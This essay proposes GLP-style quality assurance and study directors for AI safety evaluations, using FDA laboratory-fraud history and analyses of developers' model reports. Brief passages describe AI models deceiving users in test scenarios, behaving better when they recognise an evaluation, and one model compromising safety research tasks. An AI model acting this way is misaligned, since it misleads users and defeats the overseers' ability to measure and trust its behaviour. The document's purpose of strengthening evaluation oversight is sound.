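# Good Laboratory Practice quality assurance as a model for checking AI safety evaluations

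## Where Good Laboratory Practice came from and what AI safety evaluations are

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a set of legally binding rules for laboratories that test the safety of drugs, pesticides and other chemicals. The rules govern how a laboratory plans, runs, records, reports and archives a nonclinical safety study, meaning a test on animals, cells or other non-human systems that supports a regulator's decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its version in 1978, after its inspectors found that some laboratories' reports did not match what had happened there. A central requirement is a quality assurance unit, whose members take no part in the study and check that it followed its written plan and that the report agrees with the records.

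AI developers now also run safety tests and cite the results when they release a model. Readers of those results are in roughly the same position as the FDA in the early 1970s, because they have a report but can see little of the work behind it.

### Searle and Industrial Bio-Test

The FDA relied on drug companies' reports of their animal tests and did not repeat the tests itself. In July 1975 FDA witnesses told a Senate health subcommittee under Edward Kennedy that they doubted the data from G.D. Searle, a large American drug company. The agency's investigators began comparing Searle's reports with the underlying records. The Cancer Letter's *"Sloppy" Searle Studies Described by FDA at Kennedy Hearing* (1976) gives the findings that FDA Commissioner Alexander Schmidt presented to the subcommittee in January 1976.

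Some of the faults were omissions. An outside pathology firm had found in 1973 that liver and testicular tumours became more frequent at higher doses of Aldactone, a diuretic, and Searle had not passed the report on. During one study, staff had cut tissue masses out of three living animals and kept them in the experiment. Two of the masses were malignant, and Searle told the FDA about neither. Two Searle pathologists had examined the same rat slides and disagreed, and the company submitted only the second reading, which was much more favourable to the drug. Other faults were clerical, such as typing errors and computer omissions. Searle's staff went over the data from one rat study three times, and Schmidt said that the FDA was still finding mistakes in it.

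Schmidt argued that even if most of the errors were inadvertent rather than fraudulent, sloppiness was serious in itself because it was "the enemy of discovery". GLP adopted that position. An inspector only has to show that the records fail to support the report, and can leave the question of intent to a prosecutor.

At the same hearing, Daniel Searle, the firm's chief executive, called the faults "essentially systems problems" and promised better controls on how staff collected, verified and stored data. Kennedy thought this far too mild. Senator Gaylord Nelson wanted a federal agency to take over drug testing, arguing that a manufacturer testing its own product is biased even when everyone involved is conscientious. The rules the FDA eventually wrote are much closer to Searle's remedy than to Nelson's. Companies continued to test their own products or pay contractors to do it, but the law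 now required the controls.

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, was one of those contractors. It ran about 22,000 toxicology studies, more than a third of all the tests done in private American laboratories. In June 1976 Adrian Gross of the FDA and two colleagues went there to inspect a 22-month rat study of naproxen, an arthritis drug that the company Syntex sold as Naprosyn. The FDA had approved the drug only that March, and this seemed to be the only long-term cancer study supporting it.

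Acting Commissioner Sherwin Gardner described the result in testimony printed in the US Senate's *Preclinical and Clinical Testing by the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1977* (1977). The inspectors were unsure which animal was which. Original records were missing, the pathology was careless, and IBT had departed from the protocol. IBT also had not reported all the tumours it observed to Syntex, and therefore to the FDA. Syntex responded with three volumes of new data and a reconstruction of the whole study, but these did not change the reviewers' minds.

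A second IBT study, of the soap ingredient triclocarban (TCC), was if anything worse. An expert panel had already used the study's interim reports to estimate that people had a 500- to 1,000-fold margin of safety. The final report arrived in 1976, and FDA staff read the raw data. Gross described "a hopeless situation" to the senators, in which the staff could not work out how many animals had been in the study or how IBT had numbered them.

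The physical conditions partly explain the records. Keith Schneider's *Faking It* described an IBT animal room that employees called the "Swamp", where an automatic watering system installed in 1970 sprayed the cages with a cold mist. Mice drowned in their feeding troughs and rats died of exposure. Prosecutors later charged that IBT had misrepresented the TCC study as a full 24 months long, when many of the animals had been in it for much less time, and that the tables understated how many had died. In 1983, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a federal court in Chicago found three former IBT officials guilty of mail fraud and of making false statements to the government. The EPA had registered pesticides based on IBT data, and many of those products then had to go through long retesting.

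In March 1977, nine months after the inspection, naproxen was still on sale because the law required the FDA to offer a hearing before withdrawing an approval. The agency also could not find out how widespread the problems were. IBT declined to provide a complete list of the studies it had done on products the FDA regulated, and Gardner told the US Senate that he had no legal power to demand one.

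### The rules in the United States and abroad

The IBT case is more notorious, but the response was already under way by then. A limited series of laboratory inspections in 1975 had found untrained staff, omitted data and sponsors who never checked the reports they paid for. According to *Regulation of animal care and research*, Congress responded by giving the FDA 600 new posts and $16 million. The agency proposed its GLP rule in November 1976 and published the final text on 22 December 1978. The rule took effect on 20 June 1979.

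FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1978; 21 CFR Part 58) covers safety studies that support applications to research or market products the agency regulates, including drugs, food additives and medical devices. Its stated aim is to assure "the quality and integrity of the safety data". Its requirements include that each laboratory keep a master list of its studies, a record the FDA had been unable to obtain from IBT.

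The emphasis on records makes sense given what inspectors had been finding. The *Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) Handbook* (2001), a World Health Organization training manual, gives examples. Laboratories had replaced animals that died with new, improperly dosed ones without recording it. They had also borrowed blood results from the control animals of an unrelated study and adjusted raw data to fit the tables in the report. A reader could not detect any of this from the finished report alone, but might from the cage records and original worksheets, if the laboratory had been required to keep them.

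FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1984) called the early problems "the exception rather than the rule". Of the inspection reports the agency had evaluated since 1976, 72 percent showed few or no substantial departures from the rules and 4 percent showed major ones. These figures call for some caution as evidence about earlier years, because laboratories knew by then that inspectors were coming, and the FDA was citing the good results as a reason to relax the rules. It did relax them, in a revision that took effect in October 1987. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2016) moved in the other direction, proposing that laboratories run a complete quality system. The April 2023 edition of the FDA rule still had the older definitions of the quality assurance unit and the other roles.

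The EPA issued its own GLP rules in 1983. Its pesticide rule, reissued as EPA's *Good Laboratory Practice Standards* (1989), assigns responsibilities in nearly the same words as the FDA's. It also requires the applicant, the sponsor and the study director to sign a statement with each submission, declaring either that the study complied with GLP or exactly where it did not. A false statement can lead to the loss of the company's permit or to criminal prosecution.

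The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, took up GLP because of trade. If countries distrusted one another's laboratories, a chemical company would have to repeat the same animal tests for every market. In 1981 the OECD therefore adopted Principles of GLP and an agreement on mutual acceptance, which requires member countries to accept one another's safety data if the laboratory followed the Principles and the OECD's guidelines for the test. It revised the Principles in November 1997 and opened the arrangement to non-members. According to WHO, the Principles became the dominant standard worldwide. GLP now both deters laboratories from misreporting and lets regulators rely on work from laboratories they will probably never visit.

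### One rat study from plan to archive

Suppose a company needs to know whether three months of daily doses of its new drug harm rats. The company, called the **sponsor**, may use its own laboratory or hire one, but FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings* (1979) put the final responsibility for the study's quality on whoever submits it to the agency.

The laboratory may begin with a short trial to find sensible doses. The FDA exempts this work from GLP if the laboratory labels it as exploratory, though the sponsor must still submit the results. The 90-day study must follow GLP because its purpose is to estimate safety.

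Before the study starts, the laboratory's managers, known as **facility management**, must appoint a **study director**, the one scientist responsible for the whole study. They must also make sure that there are enough trained people and working equipment, and that somebody has tested the drug for identity, strength, purity and stability, because a study of the wrong substance is worthless even if everything else is done well.

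The plan goes into a protocol. In this example, it might specify three dose groups and an undosed control group, the weekly measurements, and the organs to examine at the end. The study officially begins on the day the study director signs the protocol. If the director later decides to add a blood test, that is an amendment, which needs a reason, a date and a signature. If a technician forgets to weigh the animals one Tuesday, that is a deviation, and the laboratory records it along with its likely effect on the result.

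For 90 days, technicians dose the rats, weigh them and write down what they see. The original worksheets, notes and instrument printouts are the raw data, which the FDA rule defines as whatever a person would need to reconstruct the study and evaluate the report. Meanwhile, the **quality assurance unit**, which is independent of everyone working on the study, inspects the work and reports any problems to management and the study director.

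After the last dose, a pathologist examines the tissues, and the study director interprets the results and writes the report. The quality assurance unit checks the report against the raw data and adds a signed statement giving the dates of its inspections. The director signs the report, which completes the study, and sends the protocol, raw data, specimens and report to a locked archive. The sponsor then submits the report to the regulator. Years later, inspectors from the **monitoring authority**, the government body that checks laboratories for GLP compliance, may open the archive and try to trace a number in a table back to an individual rat.

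### One AI evaluation from threat to release

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the steps in developing one. UK AISI, the British government institute that tests advanced models, wrote it before changing its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute in February 2025. Methods have changed since then, but the steps are still a usable guide. For example, an evaluation might address the risk that a model could help someone break into a company's computers.

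The evaluators start by describing the threat: who the attacker is, what that person cannot do alone, and which missing skills a model might supply. Ideally they also set a threshold in advance, meaning a result at which the developer must act. AISI presented such thresholds as a goal it was still working towards.

Next, the evaluators need **tasks**. They can't attack a real company, so they use proxies. A common one is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to find a string of text hidden on a target computer. It is important to test many areas of hacking, because AISI found that a model's performance could differ sharply from one area to another, and a low score in one was a poor guide to performance in the rest.

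Someone must then choose which **model version** to test. A developer may have several, such as a snapshot from partway through training, a copy without safeguards and the version meant for customers. The product can also change after release while keeping the same name. AISI listed new tools, further training and longer inputs as changes that might call for new tests. Confirming which version is being tested is the counterpart of testing the powder for identity.

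**Elicitation**, the effort evaluators make to get a good score from a model, heavily affects the result and has no close equivalent in the rat study. Evaluators can reword the instructions, change the settings that control how predictable the output is, train the model further on similar problems, disable its safeguards, or give it software tools and repeated attempts. If they do too little of this, the test understates what a determined attacker could achieve. If they tune their methods on the same tasks they later score, the result comes out too high, so AISI used separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

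The **harness** is the software that gives the model its task and tools and records what the model does. AISI built and published one called Inspect. If the harness fails partway through, for example because a tool stops responding, the log can look much as it would if the model had failed.

**Grading** is easy when the task is to find a hidden flag, because the model either finds it or does not. For open-ended answers, the evaluators write a marking scheme and often have another language model apply it, after checking that model's marks against those of human experts. The scores need a baseline, such as how well people or earlier models do on the same tasks. AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. It used them as a first pass, and human specialists then investigated worrying results at greater length.

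Finally, the developer writes up the results in a **report**, usually called a model report or system card, and makes a **release decision** under its safety framework, the published policy on what it will do at each level of risk. In GLP terms, the developer is often both sponsor and laboratory, which the FDA rule expressly allows. But a drug company that tests its own product then has to persuade the FDA, while AI developers have generally decided for themselves whether the results justify release.

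### How alignment evaluations differ

An alignment evaluation measures what a model tends to do, unlike a capability test, which measures what it can do. Evaluators might give a model a job in a simulated office, include an opportunity to gain some advantage by deceiving its users, and see whether it does so. They want to observe the model's ordinary behavior rather than its best performance, so the scenario must be realistic enough for that behavior to appear.

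One captured flag is strong evidence that a model can capture flags, but a tendency is a rate, and evaluators can easily miss rare conduct. If a model deceives its users in one conversation out of a thousand, and the evaluators run 300 independent conversations of the same kind, the chance that they see no deception is 0.999 to the power of 300, or about 74 percent. Grading is also harder, because somebody has to read the transcript and judge whether the model misled the user or simply made a mistake.

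A model that has learned what evaluations look like may also recognise one and behave better during it, a problem that does not arise with laboratory rats. The records of such a test could be complete and accurate and still describe only how the model behaves under observation.

### Integrity and validity

A safety study can fail in two separate ways. A study has **integrity** if the people running it did what the plan and the report describe, and the reported results match the raw data. It has **validity** if it measures what matters for the decision at hand. A 90-day rat study with flawless records has integrity but will miss a tumour that takes two years to grow.

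GLP deals with integrity. WHO states that the scientific design of a study is "not a goal of GLP". The testing guidelines govern the design, and the regulator judges its scientific value. The handbook does make the modest claim, which seems right, that GLP helps indirectly, because a laboratory that must write down a purpose and a plan will waste less effort on false starts and inconclusive work.

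The FDA's case against naproxen was that the application contained untrue statements. Richard Crout, who ran the agency's drug bureau, told the US Senate that this was "not a safety case". When asked whether naproxen caused cancer, Gross said that there was no evidence that it did, but that nobody knew that it did not. The failure of integrity had not shown that the drug was dangerous, but it had left the FDA without an answer to a question it thought it had settled.

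The second half of the arrangement is much weaker for AI. A toxicologist has an agreed guideline for the test and a regulator with decades of experience in interpreting the results. UK AISI thought the science of evaluations was too new to certify that a particular system is safe. A quality assurance unit would confirm only that the evaluators tested the stated version of the model on the stated tasks and settings, and that the report gives the scores it obtained. For elicitation, the unit could check the logs to see whether the evaluators gave the model the 50 attempts that the report mentions, but someone who knows what attackers do would have to judge whether 50 was enough.

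The question for AI is how much of that smaller claim a GLP-style quality assurance unit could certify for dangerous-capability and alignment evaluations, and how much the certificate would help someone decide whether a model is fit for release.

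## What AI developers' reports leave out about their evaluations

Outsiders learn about a developer's safety tests mainly from the model report, and in mid-2025 developers had no widely used standard for writing one. That August, in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist of the details a reader needs to judge a test. They consulted 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society.

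The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of scored questions or tasks) about chemical and biological weapons. It does not cover red-teaming, in which experts probe a model freely, or uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without AI help.

### The STREAM checklist

STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | What the report should contain |
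| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | 3 | The attacker and the capability that the test concerns; which scores would be evidence for or against that capability; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions; who wrote the answer key; who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact model version; the safeguards active during the test; the prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing limits |
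| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores; their uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts scored, who they were and what help they had, or else a reason for omitting them and another point of comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk; what evidence would have changed it; a forecast for the next few months; how long staff had to consider the results; any disagreements |

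Each criterion has a minimum, which earns a "partially satisfied", and a fuller version, which earns a "satisfied". For elicitation, the minimum is a list of the methods used. Full credit also requires details including how the evaluators designed the prompts, the limits on time or text length, and the data used for any extra training.

A report that gives scores without confidence intervals can lead readers to rank models in a way the test can't support. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide on a Canadian government site, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89 percent, so a rival that gets 87 right may be no better.

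The criterion about what would have changed the conclusion is the closest to a GLP protocol. For full credit, a developer must state whether it registered beforehand how it would interpret possible results, either publicly or with a credible third party. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the developer changed the threshold after seeing the score.

STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report on a badly flawed evaluation can meet the standard, as long as it gives readers enough information to see the flaws. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that organises published evaluation records, similarly warns that developers may present complete documentation as if it were proof of a rigorous test.

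### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report for their flagship model, or too little to compare.

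For most of the tests, two analysts independently scored every applicable criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies for comment. Only one analyst initially scored the Gemini report, because of time constraints. All three had helped write STREAM, the standard they were applying, and the reports they scored came out before it existed.

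Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No report met any of the remaining seven, even partly.

The total is 23 here and 28 in the original because the longer list includes alternatives. It has three criteria for human graders and three for automated ones, and a test normally needs only one set. It also has three criteria for tests with a human baseline and two for tests without one. Removing one set of grading criteria and the two for a missing baseline leaves 23, the most that would normally apply to a single test. Reed and colleagues do not give this explanation, but it matches their counts.

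The figure of 16 makes the individual reports look better than they are, since it takes the best example of each item from any test in any of the three. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result on any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

Many of the gaps looked easy to fill. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether the scores were worrying. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, which Google could have included without running a new experiment. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison is rough.

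The seven criteria that nobody met included sample questions, full details of elicitation, and the conditions that would have falsified the developer's conclusion. For example, Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 questions about bioweapons. Without a sample question, a reader can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or work out a plan, and the two imply quite different risks.

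### How the answer format hid a difference between two models

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio made the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well a model can find what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59 percent, which suggests o3 was no better at this kind of work.

SecureBio later recommended a harder format, in which the model must identify every correct answer. When it tested both models that way, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent, whereas OpenAI's report had shown no gap. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling. That is plausible, but 59 percent is a low ceiling, and OpenAI had also used an early question set that differed slightly from the final one, so the answer format may not explain the whole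 difference.

OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. A quality assurance unit that checked the report against the test logs would presumably have found that they matched. But OpenAI did not explain how the format might affect the comparison, as it did for a different test, ProtocolQA, which it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended answers.

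### Reports in the first half of 2026

Reed and colleagues thought that reporting was becoming more detailed, and the evidence from 2026 mostly supports them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) summarises what nine companies had published about their flagship models by 3 June 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, did not score the reports against STREAM. Its summaries may omit details from the reports, but they still allow a rough comparison of the chemical and biological tests.

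| Developer and model | Tested the released version? | Test material described | Points of comparison | Elicitation described |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Named virology and DNA tests; red-teaming by 11 experts | Expert scores and other models | Extended reasoning, search and biology tools, copies trained without refusals |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Named tests, several with question counts | Groups of 12 and 19 PhD-level experts on two tests | Repeated attempts, computer and browser tools, copies with fewer refusals |
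| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No, but it described the later changes | Named benchmarks, open-ended questions and expert scenarios | Information available on the web | Extended reasoning and multi-turn questions |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Tests of laboratory knowledge and of multi-step scientific work | Other models | Several attempts, biology tools, copies trained without refusals |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | No statement listed | Five topic areas | Human scores and other models | Copies without safeguards |

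For a troubleshooting test built from 52 laboratory protocols, OpenAI reported the number of experts in the baseline (12) and the score of an expert at the 80th percentile (36.4 percent). These details are useful because they make clear which humans OpenAI meant, which the phrase "above human level" would not.

The evidence on elicitation is less clear because the index lists only general methods, such as giving the model tools, while STREAM requires prompts, limits and settings for full credit. The index therefore can't show whether developers have closed the gap in reporting that Reed and colleagues found.

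Google's details are also split between two documents. The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to a longer safety report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, and several of the elicitation methods appear only in that report. STREAM would give no credit for those methods, because it counts only what is in the model's own report. The rule is strict but sensible here, since readers of the two documents have to work out which of the older model's test conditions still applied to the newer one.

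Some developers published much less. xAI did not assign Grok 4.1 a risk level under its own safety framework. The Future of Life Institute found no chemical or biological evaluations for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. Z.ai said it had tested the released version of GLM-5 but gave no details.

Timing is a problem too. According to the index, laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments before or at the same time as they deploy a new frontier model. A report published after deployment cannot help customers decide whether to start using the model. A report published on time can still be rushed. McCaslin and colleagues note that in some past releases staff had only hours or days to consider the results before launch, which is why STREAM includes a criterion on the time available. The US standards agency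 NIST has begun drafting templates for public AI documentation, as described in MLex's *NIST seeks input on draft version of US AI documentation standards* (2026), but these will not give developers more time to complete the documentation.

A fuller report can still give a misleading impression. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, criticises how Anthropic presented one result. UK AISI had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included this in its report, but in Simula's view placed it under a reassuring headline. Anthropic's summary described the model's alignment as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's and slightly behind Mythos Preview's. The dispute is about emphasis, so comparing the report with the logs would not resolve it.

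### Published corrections

Anthropic lists corrections at the front of some of its reports. These corrections are useful evidence about the kinds of error that a developer's own review misses.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On 11 June it corrected three sets of figures that gave one model's name in place of the other. On 25 June it corrected its account of BenchCAD, a test in the section on multimodal skills. The report had described a grading change that the company had not yet made when it ran the tests behind the published scores. The same day, it changed the alignment risk in the executive summary from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the report.

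Anthropic corrected similar errors in April. One day after publishing the report on Claude Mythos Preview, also titled *System Card* (2026), it removed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had misattributed to Mythos Preview. It also updated its account of an outside group's findings to match the latest version of the group's report. Two days later, it revised its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) to clarify that its red-teaming had covered one key component of a monitoring system rather than the whole system.

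The BenchCAD correction did not concern a safety test, and most of the others were small. But a quality assurance unit exists to catch these kinds of errors: results under the wrong model's name, a reported method that differs from the one used, or a claim broader than the work behind it. An auditor with access to the run records could have found the grading error before publication, without knowing anything about the subject of the test. Anthropic does not state in these lists how it found the mistakes. The lists also do not show that its reports are worse than other developers', because a developer that publishes no corrections may not have looked for errors.

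Risk levels also need careful wording because a real change can look like a clerical one. Anthropic's June summary used the word "low" by mistake. In its later report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company actually raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Unpublished, unrecorded and unchecked

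A detail missing from a developer's report may still be in its files. OpenAI, for instance, sets "indicative thresholds" for its tests in advance, according to Reed and colleagues, but had not published them for o3.

Developers have good reasons to keep some material private. A bioweapons test may contain hazardous questions and answers, and an account of how evaluators got past a model's safeguards could show attackers how to do the same. Test questions and answers can also leak into the training data of later models and inflate those models' scores. Reed and colleagues add that elicitation methods may be commercially valuable, although they are guessing at the developers' motives.

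These reasons apply to only some of the omissions. Publishing the number of questions, the model version or the level of agreement between graders would rarely help an attacker. If the questions are hazardous, a developer can publish one example with the dangerous parts removed. ISED Canada recommends different levels of disclosure for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer itself. STREAM gives credit for a withheld detail if an independent third party has seen it and the report includes that party's statement. An internal quality assurance unit can also read the full prompts and test questions without publishing them.

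An omission is worse if nobody recorded the detail. If the evaluators did not save the settings for a run, or note that a tool had stopped working, the company cannot supply the information later. It is unclear how often this happens, because Reed and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute both relied on what companies had disclosed, and a reader cannot tell from a disclosure whether the company withheld a missing detail or never had it. In the BenchCAD case, Anthropic evidently kept good enough records to establish which grading method had produced its scores.

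Finally, a developer can record and publish a claim that no outsider has checked. The Future of Life Institute looked at whether nine companies had hired independent experts to verify the accuracy and conduct of their internal dangerous-capability evaluations, and as of 3 June 2026 it found no mention of this at any of them. Several of the companies did have outside groups run separate tests, but such a group might find the same weakness in a model without learning whether the developer's own table was right. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that these groups also often have limited access, information and time.

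Repeating the developer's test is often impossible. Simula found that several of the strongest results in Anthropic's June report depended on internal software, private methods, large computing budgets or settings unavailable in the public model. It also found that similar practices were common across the industry. The alternative is to check the report against the original records, as GLP inspectors do. For most AI evaluations, those records would be the logs, the grading files and the exact version of the model.

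## The study director as the one person responsible for a study

When an auditor compares a report with its records, some of the differences will need explaining, and in a large project several teams may each know part of the explanation. GLP makes one scientist, the study director, responsible for the whole study. Under the FDA rule (21 CFR 58.33), the director is "the single point of study control" and is responsible for how the laboratory carries out the study and analyses, interprets and reports the results.

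### From the first signature to the archive

Under OECD's *The Role and Responsibilities of the Study Director in GLP Studies* (1999), before a study begins the director gives the plan to quality assurance staff to check, makes sure management has committed enough people and materials, and then signs and dates the plan. Everyone working on the study gets a copy.

During the study, the director must make sure that staff follow the plan, record the data accurately and note unforeseen events as they happen. If the heating in an animal room fails overnight, for example, the director has to find out, decide what to do and record how the failure might affect the results. The director doesn't have to watch every measurement. Some laboratories had read the word "verified" in the FDA's rule as requiring this, so in the 1980s the FDA proposed dropping the word. It eventually kept the word and explained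 that the person collecting the data and that person's supervisor normally do the checking. The director has to make sure they do it.

The OECD allows the director to sign the final report only if it is a complete, true and accurate account of the study. By signing, the director accepts responsibility for the validity of the data. The OECD also requires the director to make a compliance statement that identifies which aspects of the study followed GLP and which did not. The director can therefore honestly sign the report of a study with faults, but must disclose in it, for instance, that a contractor did not comply with GLP. FDA's *Organization & Personnel*, which compares the American and OECD rules, lists no separate compliance statement under the FDA's rule, only a duty to assure that the study follows the regulations.

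Finally, the director sends the records to the archive. Some laboratories wanted management to do this, since management already kept the records. The FDA refused, because the archive is the lasting proof of what happened and someone who knows the study has to make sure it is complete.

The director's responsibility is broader than the quality assurance unit's. The director usually designs the study and always draws its overall conclusions, and so has to defend the scientific choices as well as the records. In an AI evaluation, the director would have to answer whether 50 attempts per task were enough.

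### Why the FDA insisted on one person

In the 1980s several commenters objected that the FDA's description of the study director's role was unclear and seemed to require technical competence in every part of a study. One wanted the director only to coordinate the work. The FDA replied that the director need not be competent in every area, but it kept the role as it was. Its inspectors had found that when nobody had overall charge, staff could get conflicting instructions and carry out the protocol badly. Without a director, a chemist, a pathologist and a statistician can each do careful work and assume that somebody else has checked whether the animals received the right batch.

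The rule gets harder to apply when several organisations share a study. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings Post Conference Report* (1979) considers a company that hires another to implant test material in animals and send back the tissue. Both companies count as testing facilities, but only the first appoints a study director. The second puts a scientist in charge of the animal work, and that scientist writes a report that goes into the final one. A deputy may fill in when the study director is on holiday, but a study may not have two directors at once.

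The OECD calls the scientist in charge of work at another site a **principal investigator**. This person ensures that the delegated part follows the plan and GLP, and tells the director about anything that might affect the study's objectives. The director relies on the investigator for that part but remains responsible for the whole study. The FDA proposed similar terms in 2016, under which directors could delegate certain responsibilities to a principal investigator but not overall responsibility, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2016). The biotechnology trade association BIO objected to another part of the proposal, which gave sponsors more duties. It argued that these would not improve studies and that the director is the single point of control once a study has begun. The FDA was still quoting the old rule in warning letters from 2025.

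Directors also fall ill or resign. Management decides on a replacement and documents the reasons, and the new director works with quality assurance staff to find out whether the study has complied with GLP so far. For a short absence, the laboratory can delegate the work or move a critical step to another date. A director returning from even a week away has to check whether anything went wrong. Under OECD guidance posted in August 2026, if a finished report needs correcting after the director has left the laboratory, a newly appointed director signs the correction, which must state that the original director has left.

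### How the role breaks down

A director with too many studies cannot know any of them well. The OECD sets no maximum, but expects management to check each director's workload on the master schedule before assigning another study. FDA's *Part III* instructs inspectors to make the same check and to assess how involved the director actually was. If the director works off-site, inspectors read the correspondence with the laboratory.

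Some directors sign reports without knowing what is in the data. FDA's *Mid-Link Testing Company, Ltd* (2024) is a warning letter to a Chinese laboratory that tests medical devices. In several of its studies, multiple animals had gained exactly half a gram between weighings. A study director told the inspectors that when technicians could not get a stable reading, they added an amount to the previous day's weight and recorded the result. These invented weights went into the final report. The laboratory's own investigation had found that the study supervisor "did not pay attention to the data".

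The report in *Mid-Link* was at least based on the study's own records, although those records were bad. According to FDA's *CCIC Huatongwei International Inspection Co., Ltd* (2025), a study director at a laboratory in Suzhou wrote reports from templates that already contained observations, results and conclusions. Nine studies under four different directors shared six photocopied pages of source data, including the technicians' signatures, so a signature there clearly gave very little assurance. The laboratory admitted that its study director did not clearly understand the responsibilities of the job.

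Pressure from the sponsor is harder to see in the records. The FDA's *Jiangsu Kerbio Medical Technology Group Co* (2025) describes 12 studies in which the director, at the sponsor's request, changed the final report after testing had ended. The director replaced the tested product's photograph or changed details such as its lot number, material or size. Some of these changes may have been honest corrections, and the FDA cited them as failures in handling the product rather than as a breach of the director's duties. But a director who changes the product's identifying details on request no longer controls the study, and a reader can't be sure what the laboratory tested.

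The FDA has found similar problems at other laboratories. In fiscal year 2024 it made 37 GLP inspections and issued written observations after 17 of them. Failures by study directors were one of the four main themes, along with management, written procedures and training. In fiscal 2022, when 13 of 29 inspections led to written observations, the FDA listed study director oversight among the top three problem areas. These figures cover only the laboratories inspected in those years, so they can't show how common such failures are elsewhere. They do show that more than 40 years after the rule took effect, appointing a study director still doesn't guarantee that the director oversees the study properly.

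### Who answers for an AI evaluation now

AI developers' safety frameworks mostly assign responsibility for decisions about a model rather than for a test. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff compile a report on the model's capabilities, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the model has stayed below the company's threshold. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive or their designee makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, the plan for responding to a dangerous capability goes to internal councils for approval.

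None of these policies requires a named person to sign for an individual evaluation. Developers normally issue model reports in the company's name. Any list of contributors credits people for their work but does not show who vouches for a particular table. A developer may well have an internal owner for each test, but readers do not learn who that person is or what they have confirmed.

The Responsible Scaling Officer's job covers every test and every model, so it is closer to facility management than to a study director's role. The officer can reasonably answer for whether the company applied its policy, but is unlikely to know whether a search tool stopped working during one night's runs. Mistakes like the one in Anthropic's account of the BenchCAD grading can easily get through if one group runs a test, another writes it up and nobody signs for both.

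### A biological-risk evaluation with five signatures

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can help someone with little training rescue failed virology experiments. An outside biosecurity group has written 150 questions and an answer key. The developer's elicitation team will ask the model each question ten times, producing 1,500 answers. A language model will grade all of them, and virologists from a contractor will grade 300 to check whether the automated grades are reliable.

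The developer appoints a scientist from its evaluation staff as study director. She signs a plan that fixes the model checkpoint (a saved version of the model), the question set, the tools, the grading instructions and the score that would cause concern. The other participants sign for their own parts.

| Participant | Nearest role in GLP | What that person signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head of the outside task-writing group | Supplier | Which version of the questions and key the group delivered, and who reviewed it |
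| Leader of the elicitation team | Study staff with delegated duties | That the team used the planned checkpoint, prompts and tools, with a list of failed runs |
| Lead virologist at the grading contractor | Principal investigator | That qualified graders marked the 300 answers according to the instructions, and how often they disagreed |
| Engineer in charge of the automated grader | Person responsible for a computerised system | Which grading model and instructions the system used, and how well its marks matched the virologists' |
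| Study director | Study director | The plan, any changes to it, the final report and the compliance statement |

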